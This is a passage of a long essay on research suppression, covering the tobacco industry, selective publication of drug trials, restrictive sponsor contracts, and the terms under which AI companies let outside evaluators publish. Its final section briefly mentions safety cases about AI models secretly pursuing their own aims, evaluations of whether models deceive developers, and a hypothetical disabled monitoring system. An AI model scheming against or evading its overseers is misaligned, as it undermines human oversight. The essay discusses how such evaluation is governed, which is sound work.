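That November the company's president came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told him to expand the laboratory, but on April 5 they ordered him to shut it down that afternoon and kill the animals. He was told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

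DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and the company refused. The next year he and his former colleague Paul Mele presented some of the work at conferences and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. A company lawyer wrote twice, threatening action in the second letter. One paper was already in print, but DeNoble withdrew the other, the lever-pressing study, for the second time. The US Surgeon General did not have that study when concluding in 1988 that nicotine was addictive.

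The study became public only in 1994, when the head of the Food and Drug Administration mentioned it at a congressional subcommittee hearing and the chairman, Henry Waxman, released it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that DeNoble had "inexplicably" withdrawn it, and it must have looked that way to anyone outside the company. On April 28, DeNoble and Mele testified to Waxman's subcommittee, shortly after tobacco executives had sworn there that their products were not addictive, as TIME's *Is That Smoke, Or Do I Smell a Rat?* recounts.

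Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had appeared, according to the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*. It would not discuss the withdrawn paper. DeNoble's testimony covers enough of his laboratory's work to check that reply:

| Subject of the study | Result | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
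| Collapse after nicotine injections | Rats showed a distinctive collapse | Allowed publication in 1981 |
| Brain area behind the collapse | The group located it | Refused |
| Lever pressing | Rats worked to get nicotine | Approved, then ordered withdrawal |
| Tolerance | Rats needed higher doses over time | Refused |
| Nicotine with acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke | The two together were more rewarding than the sum of their separate effects | Kept confidential |
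| Withdrawal | No change in behaviour when nicotine stopped | Encouraged publication |

The reply was accurate in that the company did clear a nicotine paper for publication. But DeNoble said that the company encouraged him to publish only the withdrawal experiments, which suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. His manager called that result "Most important for PM and the industry" in a 1983 memo. This is selective publication within a single laboratory. The acetaldehyde work is a less clear case, because executives discussed using it in a product and the company might have kept it secret for commercial reasons. The company's letters confirm that it refused permission and threatened him, but the account of why it closed the laboratory comes from DeNoble's recollection.

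### The government's case against the industry

In 1999 the United States sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under a civil racketeering law, accusing them of deceiving the public for decades about smoking. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months. The court received almost 14,000 exhibits and testimony from 84 witnesses in person and 162 in writing.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the manufacturers in August 2006. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces her finding that they "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. They did this to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. She attributed these acts to "different Defendants, at different times", so not every company necessarily did all of them.

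The evidence also included a case that came close to a decision not to pursue research. According to the D.C. Circuit, internal documents showed that the manufacturers considered their own research on secondhand smoke risky because it might produce unfavourable results. They continued to fund work on the subject through the Center for Indoor Air Research, a separate body they set up to give the research an appearance of independence.

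Waxman conceded in 1994 that Philip Morris probably had no legal duty to publish DeNoble's paper, only a moral one. Kessler's ruling is consistent with that view. She treated the suppression of research as one part of a scheme to defraud smokers. The other parts were false statements, such as denying that nicotine was addictive when the companies' own research indicated that it was. A company that withheld the same research but said nothing in public would have been harder to sue for fraud.

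The companies argued in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the specific requirements of the racketeering law. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, disagreed on most of the case and found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas alleged. The government failed to prove, for example, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The companies also argued that no court order was needed because they had already settled with the states. Kessler rejected this argument too, partly because the companies had not fully complied with the settlement. She issued no order against one manufacturer, Liggett, which had admitted that smoking causes cancer and had cooperated with the authorities.

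In 2009 the appeals court rejected the companies' defences based on free speech and the right to petition the government, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009). It upheld the manufacturers' liability, dismissed the two trade organisations from the case and sent four points about the remedies back to Kessler. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Appendix 14.2*. The companies then argued that a 2009 law giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes had made Kessler's order unnecessary, but they lost again, according to *D.C. Circuit Rules For Public Health And Against Tobacco Companies* (2012).

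### What the archives leave out

A survey of published papers could not have revealed the 1947 "dynamite" remark or the months lawyers spent in DeNoble's laboratory. People wrote most of these documents for colleagues, long before they expected a judge to read them, so the documents are better evidence of motive than anything the companies said later.

These documents are much worse evidence of how common suppression is. Plaintiffs usually sue once independent researchers have linked a product to an illness, so court archives mostly contain suppression that failed. The archives would not include a company that hid a risk nobody else found, or one that published its bad results promptly and changed the product before many people were hurt. These two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell from the archives which bias is larger.

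Within a case, each side picks the documents that help it. A plaintiff's lawyer who finds one memo ordering a scientist to withdraw a paper has no reason to count the papers that the same company approved. The Brown & Williamson researchers considered all the material they could get, but somebody else had chosen which documents to leak. Some historians who use such records also take part in the lawsuits. Columbia Mailman School discloses that David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who wrote about fraudulent safety tests of industrial chemicals, have served as expert witnesses for the City of Seattle and others. The documents they quote are still genuine, but their involvement is a reason to want the rest of the archive open. Kessler ordered the companies to give the public access to their internal documents for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*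 (2006), so other researchers can look for documents the litigants passed over.

Even an open archive is incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million during the case for failing to preserve evidence. A week after DeNoble's laboratory closed, he returned to open a safe for the company and found that the cages, the equipment and all the data were gone.

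## Drug trials: comparing regulators' files with journals

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including those in which the drug did no better than a placebo, but it doesn't have to submit them to a journal. Anyone who obtains the FDA's files can therefore list the trials and check which ones journals published. Court archives rarely contain such a list.

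Companies also have little room to make the results in these files look better. Before each trial, the company has to set out in a protocol how it will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded. When the company applies for approval, it reports the result of the planned analysis and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check that result.

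### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. In the reviews they found 74 short-term trials that compared an approved dose with a placebo, involving 12,564 adult patients. They then searched databases and reference lists for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, finally by certified letter with a deadline.

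Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues took the first comparison of drug and placebo in each article's results as the one a reader would think most important, and checked whether it agreed with the FDA's verdict. They called a trial questionable if the FDA considered it neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others.

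| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them, or 94%, as positive. The FDA had accepted 37 of those 48 as positive, but not the other 11. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, were positive.

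Unpublished trials and favourable write-ups both contributed to this gap. If the same 23 trials had gone unpublished but every article had matched the FDA's assessment, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. If all 74 trials had been published but the same 11 articles had presented their trials as positive, the figure would have been 49 of 74 (66%).

In each of those 11 trials, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, but the article presented a favourable result as if it were the main one. Two of the articles gave the failed outcome less prominence, and the other nine left it out.

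Turner and colleagues also measured how large the drugs' benefit appeared. Their effect size divides the average difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation, which makes trials using different scales comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journals' figure was 11% to 69% higher.

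The average effect size, by the FDA's figures, was 0.37 for trials that reached journals and 0.15 for those that didn't. The absence of unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap. The rest arose because journal articles reported larger effects than the FDA had for the same trials.

This difference is modest for an individual patient. If results follow a normal distribution, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo about 59% of the time at an effect size of 0.31, and about 61% of the time at 0.41. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. The journals misled doctors much more about how often trials succeeded than about how well the drugs worked.

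The count of 23 missing trials is probably a little too high. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once, and some of the 23 may have appeared in those articles.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing main result clearly reported, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. The new paper counts one of the older trials differently from the original.

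Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. Five of those six tested one drug, vilazodone. Its developers had run seven trials, and journals published only the two that succeeded.

The last two were trials of desvenlafaxine that appeared only in a joint article. Neither had succeeded on its primary outcome. The article pooled them, handled patients who dropped out differently from how the trials had planned, and reported a significant benefit in its abstract. It did not give the separate result of each trial until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the FDA's figures, the difference from placebo was small enough to be due to chance.

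The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the newer drugs had a smaller effect in the FDA's files, 0.24, so the relative inflation fell less, from about a third to about a fifth. Turner and colleagues found no inflation when they counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That analysis is less reassuring than it looks, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

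With only four drugs, one company's behaviour can change the overall figures a great deal. Vilazodone accounts for most of the remaining bias, while the two drugs approved in 2013 showed none. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major part in the improvement, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. They also note that researchers using similar methods found bias in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety, but less than for antidepressants.

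In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy made the same complaint about a more recent antidepressant. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, he argued that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published a trial as clearly positive when the FDA had judged it negative. He reported spending more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, which few doctors could do for every drug they prescribe.

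### Changed outcomes in the gabapentin trials

A company must file the trials it uses to seek approval, but doctors can also prescribe a drug "off-label", for conditions the FDA has not approved it to treat. Gabapentin, an anti-seizure drug that Pfizer sold as Neurontin, had several such uses, including migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Researchers relied on company documents made public through litigation to find out what the drug's trials were originally meant to measure.

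In 2009 Swaroop Vedula and colleagues compared protocols and internal research reports with 12 published articles on gabapentin trials. In eight of the articles, the primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* describes how some articles omitted the original outcome, some replaced it with a secondary outcome, and some introduced a new one. Some other gabapentin trials never reached a journal, but counting those would not have revealed the changed outcomes in the published articles.

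Changing a trial's outcome after seeing the results makes an ineffective drug more likely to appear effective. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, an outcome chosen in advance has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug with a p-value below 0.05. The chance that at least one of the ten will favour it at that level is about 22%, and researchers who choose after seeing the results can report that one. Readers who see only the chosen outcome cannot tell whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the results.

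A change of outcome can also be innocent. For example, researchers may find that a questionnaire confuses patients and replace it before anyone has seen the results. The article should then mention the change. Vedula and colleagues later found that articles on gabapentin also differed from the internal documents in how they described the analyses, which include decisions about which patients to count.

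Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and pointed out that the 2009 study grew out of a report written for litigation. That origin is a reason to check the study's comparisons, but it does not explain why a protocol and an article would name different primary outcomes. Investigators on a trial in patients with nerve injuries also responded to the criticism in a letter, *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (Gordh, Jensen and Kalso, 2010).

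### Harms under another name

Most of this evidence concerns benefits. If a company withholds a trial in which its drug failed, patients may accept side effects for less benefit than their doctors expect, but the trial itself may contain no findings about risk. Neither of Turner's two comparisons examined safety, but his group had found in separate work that reports of serious adverse events in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

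Study 329 shows how an article can obscure a harm. In this trial, 275 adolescents with major depression received paroxetine (Paxil), an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial ran from 1994 to 1998 at 12 academic centres in North America. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, made paroxetine and funded the trial. In 2001 Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

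McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting*, reviewed about 10,000 pages of the company's internal documents and reported that in 1998 it had hired an outside firm to draft the journal article from the company's report of the trial. The article's authors deny that it was ghostwritten.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the protocol and the trial data. On a standard depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. Neither drug did better than placebo on any outcome the protocol had specified. Paroxetine increased serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

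Part of the disagreement about harm came from how events were labeled. The new team obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each person, for about a third of the patients. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System (TRS)*, the team concluded that the original researchers had miscategorized some events, such as by labeling suicidality as "mood lability". A reader with only a summary table could not have discovered this, because the table would use the same labels.

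Deciding how to label an event takes judgement, and some of the new team had conflicts of interest of their own. David Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents in a class action over Study 329. In an email to The Brown Daily Herald, reported in *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), Keller stood by the original conclusions and cited two outside experts who thought the reanalysis did not make them obsolete. He and nine co-authors replied formally in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). But the finding of increased suicidality fits other evidence. When the FDA pooled antidepressant trials in young people, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, according to *Relabeling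 the Medications We Call Antidepressants*.

New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine in children. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of federal charges. One allegation was that it had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025).

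The article has not been retracted. In September 2025 the attorney George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern, its first warning to readers in the 24 years since the article was published. Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, complained that the notice did not specify the concerns. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that a journal article was a consumer good under the law he had used. The judge did not rule on the science. The journal had not announced the result of its own review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared in April.

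### Heart attacks on rofecoxib

Turner and colleagues (2008) mention the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, as another case of selectively published safety data. In the VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The published figures corresponded to 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The data Merck gave the FDA included three more, all on rofecoxib.

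The journal's editors issued an expression of concern in December 2005. They wrote that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for cardiovascular events. That cut-off was a month earlier than the one for stomach and bowel problems, on which rofecoxib did better than naproxen.

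Omitting the three cases lowered the ratio from five to one to just over four to one, so even the published figures should have worried a careful reader. The article's wording probably mattered more, because it described the rate of heart attacks as lower on naproxen and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

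### Sponsorship across medicine

These drugs may be unusually bad cases, since researchers and lawyers had reasons to look closely at them. Researchers can get a broader picture by comparing trials according to who paid for them.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to have favourable efficacy results. If half of the other studies favoured a product, for example, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

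The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, though only six papers had examined this. Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias by the usual signs of a weak study. They listed other ways it could arise, from the choice of question to "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). They could not say how much larger the benefits looked in sponsored studies, because the 19 papers on that question reported their data differently and had inconsistent results (Global Family Doctor, *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*).

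The pattern also appears in recent, highly cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages may be high partly because researchers tend to cite successful trials more.

### What else could explain the gap

Company-funded trials may succeed more often because companies choose them better. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has usually seen years of earlier results and dropped the least promising drugs, while a university researcher may be testing a drug with less chance of working. This could explain some of the difference that Lundh and colleagues found, but it cannot explain the gap in the antidepressant trials. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with journal reports of the same trials, and better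 choices would raise the success rate equally in both.

The unpublished antidepressant trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Some may have had flaws, but well-funded companies had designed them to international guidelines. The pattern remains even without the questionable trials, as articles agreed with the FDA for 37 of 38 positive trials but only 3 of 24 negative ones.

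Journals' preferences are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the 22 missing unfavourable trials, but they are a poor explanation for the 11 that journals printed as positive. Editors may find a failed trial dull, and the companies could have submitted all 22 and had them rejected. Turner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether sponsors and authors failed to submit papers, journals rejected them, or both. For the 11 published trials, an editor might have asked for more emphasis on a strong result. But if nine of those manuscripts arrived without the primary outcome, an editor who hadn't seen the protocols would not have known anything was missing.

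Authors may also lose interest in a disappointing result and never publish it. This explanation is more plausible for an academic with other projects than for a company that has already written up the trial for the FDA. Still, a company's publications manager with time for five papers might start with the five successful trials and never get to the rest. Doctors would then not learn about the failed trials, even though nobody had decided to hide them.

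Researchers cannot separate these possibilities using the FDA's files, which record what a trial found but not why it went unpublished. An unpublished trial looks the same in them whether an executive vetoed the paper or several journals rejected it. Even the academic who would have been named as an author may not have had the final say, since some contracts give the sponsor control over publication. The files also don't show non-pursuit. To find out who made a decision, researchers need emails, drafts and contracts. They had thousands of pages of these for Study 329, but the authors still dispute who wrote the article.

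## Contracts that give companies a say over publication

A regulator's file shows that a trial went unpublished, but only the contract shows who had the right to stop publication. Companies that pay outside researchers or give them data often want a review clause, which lets the company read, comment on, delay, redact or veto what the researchers write. In medicine, researchers have audited hundreds of these agreements. Far fewer agreements are public in social media and AI, though some AI evaluators have described theirs in detail.

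### From comment to veto

Suppose the chatbot company lets a university psychologist study its late-night users. Under the mildest clause, the company can read her draft and comment within, say, 30 days, and she can ignore the comments. This helps her if an engineer notices that she misread a column in the logs. The company also gets a month to prepare its answer to the press.

A timed delay lets the company hold the paper for a fixed period, often so that it can apply for a patent or fix a fault before anyone exploits it. A ninety-day delay may not harm the public, unless lawmakers or regulators needed the finding during that time.

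A redaction right lets the company remove material it considers confidential, so how much it can remove depends on how the contract defines "confidential." The psychologist would lose nothing she needs if the term covered only users' names. But if it covered all non-public information, the company could remove every number in her results, because they all came from its logs.

If the company owns the data, the researcher can use them only as it permits. The company could refuse to let another scientist check her analysis, or it could publish its own first.

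Finally, a veto means the researcher cannot publish without the company's consent. The Saranac agreement combined a veto with ownership of the results.

This order is approximate, because a veto that lapses after 60 days is weaker than an unlimited right to redact. Clauses can also reinforce each other. If a company owns the data and has the right to comment, it can say the psychologist's analysis is wrong, and nobody else can check.

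### What audits of drug trials found

Ethics committees keep the protocols of the trials they approve, and many protocols describe who may publish the results. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, read the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that a Copenhagen committee had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) restricted publication. In 22 (50%), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles published from these trials mentioned the restrictions.

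Some sponsors could also act before there was anything to publish. In 16 of the trials they had access to the data as it accumulated, and in another 16 they could stop the trial at any time for any reason, which made a veto over the paper unnecessary.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined a much larger sample: 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the trial protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those (86%), the company could disapprove the manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 placed no constraint on publication, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not obtain.

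The 86% figure shows that few researchers could publish without any company review, but it doesn't show how many companies had a veto, because it combines the strongest clause with the mildest. Readers would seldom have known about these restrictions. Of the trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could read, 268 were published in journals, and 197 of the articles (74%) didn't mention the agreement. In 18 cases the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish, although the protocol restricted them.

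American medical schools reported stricter standards. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed research administrators at 107 schools. More than 85% said their office would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish. They disagreed about subtler terms:

| Proposed term | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
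|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Investigators may not share data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A school might bar a sponsor from suppressing a paper but allow it to write the first draft, which gives the sponsor a good opportunity to frame the results.

The American administrators described the terms they would accept, while the European and Canadian protocols record terms that someone did accept, so the two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Companies also run many trials at hospitals and private clinics that have no university contracts office. A university's policy protects a researcher only if someone applies it before she signs a contract.

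### Betty Dong's levothyroxine study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made Synthroid, agreed to fund a study by Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take every day, usually for life. The company hoped to show that cheaper versions were not equivalent to Synthroid. Dong signed a contract that forbade publication without the company's written consent, even though university policy did not permit such a clause.

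Dong's team gave 22 women Synthroid, a rival brand and two generic versions in turn, and measured hormone levels in their blood. By the end of 1990 the team had found that the four products were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next few years criticising the study's methods and the way Dong had run it. The university investigated and found only minor problems.

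Dong submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994. The journal accepted it in November and planned to print it on January 25, 1995. That month Boots invoked the contract and threatened legal action. University lawyers told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves without the university's help, so Dong withdrew the paper less than two weeks before it was due to appear.

In 1995, Boots's own scientists published a reanalysis of Dong's results in another journal, concluding that the study was too flawed to show the products were equivalent. The consent clause allowed Boots to present her data to doctors while preventing her from doing so herself.

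The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in April 1996. The Food and Drug Administration then criticised the company's claims about Synthroid, and Knoll, which had since bought Boots's drug business, dropped its objection. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong's team had its results and 27 months after the planned date. Knoll apologised for the delay but continued to dispute the methods.

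The finding of equivalence concerned value for money rather than risk, so the delay caused no physical injuries. Dong's team estimated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching from Synthroid to one of the other products. At that rate, the 27-month delay cost patients and insurers up to $800 million. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many doctors would have kept prescribing the familiar brand.

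The case is unusually well documented because Dong had reached the last stage of publication at a major journal and a newspaper took an interest. If she had read her contract in 1990 and decided not to write the paper, the ethics committee would have the same protocol on file, but the public would have heard nothing.

### How often researchers hold results back

Surveys can reveal some of these less visible cases. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) reports answers from 2,167 scientists at the 50 American universities with the most federal funding for health research. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Many had done so to apply for a patent, but 28% of those who delayed, or between 5% and 6% of all respondents, said that one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results.

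In the survey, scientists who had commercialised their research had about three times the odds of reporting a publication delay. This fits with commercial pressure, but scientists who work on patentable discoveries have other reasons to delay publication. The survey also doesn't establish who found the results undesired. Some respondents may have been protecting a favourite theory rather than a sponsor.

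A later survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), asked more directly about sponsors. It contacted lead academic authors from the 200 industry-funded trials whose high rates of sponsor involvement were described earlier. Of the 80 who replied, three said the company had delayed publication and nine described disagreements, mostly about design or reporting. Most thought the collaboration had been beneficial. Because all 200 trials had been published in leading journals, the survey could not cover trials whose sponsors had permanently blocked publication.

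### The 2020 election study

The academics who worked with Meta to study the 2020 US election had some of the best publication terms that outside researchers have obtained from a technology company. Two political communication scholars, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led 17 academics who worked with Meta's researchers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. The team registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content.

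Meta could reject a proposed study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could check that manuscripts complied with its privacy and legal obligations, but it could not block a paper because of its findings.

The academics agreed to an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who published his assessment, "Independence by permission", in *Science* alongside the first papers in July 2023. He thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to know what data existed and how the platforms worked. Outside researchers cannot request data they don't know exists, and employees have little incentive to mention it. Wagner also reported that Meta influenced the workflow in ways that affected which studies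 came out first.

Stroud and Tucker could reply that their protections covered the main danger. A company that disliked a result had no right to hide it, and it could not persuade the academics to switch to a more convenient outcome without departing from a public plan. That put them in a much stronger position than Dong. Wagner's criticism concerns the earlier decisions about what to study and which data to use, which publication clauses do not cover.

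The agreement also didn't stop Meta from interpreting the results for the public. When the papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the main features of its platforms did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. But the experiments had changed people's feeds for only about three months, around a single election.

### What AI companies let evaluators publish

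AI companies have begun to give third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their systems or safety practices, access to non-public models and records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that this access usually depends on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

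Outside reviewers with the least access to a company's information face the mildest terms. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six outside reviewers examined the argument and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The company clarified one claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft. The reviewers were free to criticise the argument, and they disputed, for example, DeepMind's assumption that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. But because they worked from published material, they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument when it decided to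 release the model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, works much more closely with the companies. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, which in effect gave the companies a veto. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up that right. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves.

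#### Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says some information has to stay private, either because malicious actors could use it or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive.

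Press coverage emphasised different parts of this arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic could not silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had kept the power to require redactions. Three weeks later, METR published a report that supported both accounts.

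#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had said in September it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Computer security researchers commonly wait for a fix before publishing, because attackers can use an unpatched flaw. That reason is weaker for a finding that gives attackers nothing to exploit, such as the finding that a test overstates how honest a model is.

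Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

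That last term could keep important information from the public. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. She may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to want confirmation before Apollo publishes the claim. But if there is no log and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can't publish what she said. It can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

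The agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a different gap. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. During the six-week pilot, Transluce staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. The agreement therefore has the effect of a veto over those results, whatever the tests find. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the full, unredacted findings.

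Goodfire studies how AI models work internally. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

Critics have focused more on access than on publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request for access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

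Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". By early December, Apollo had already complained about its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Dong had no comparable right in 1995, and doctors who wondered what had happened to her study did not find out until a newspaper reported it.

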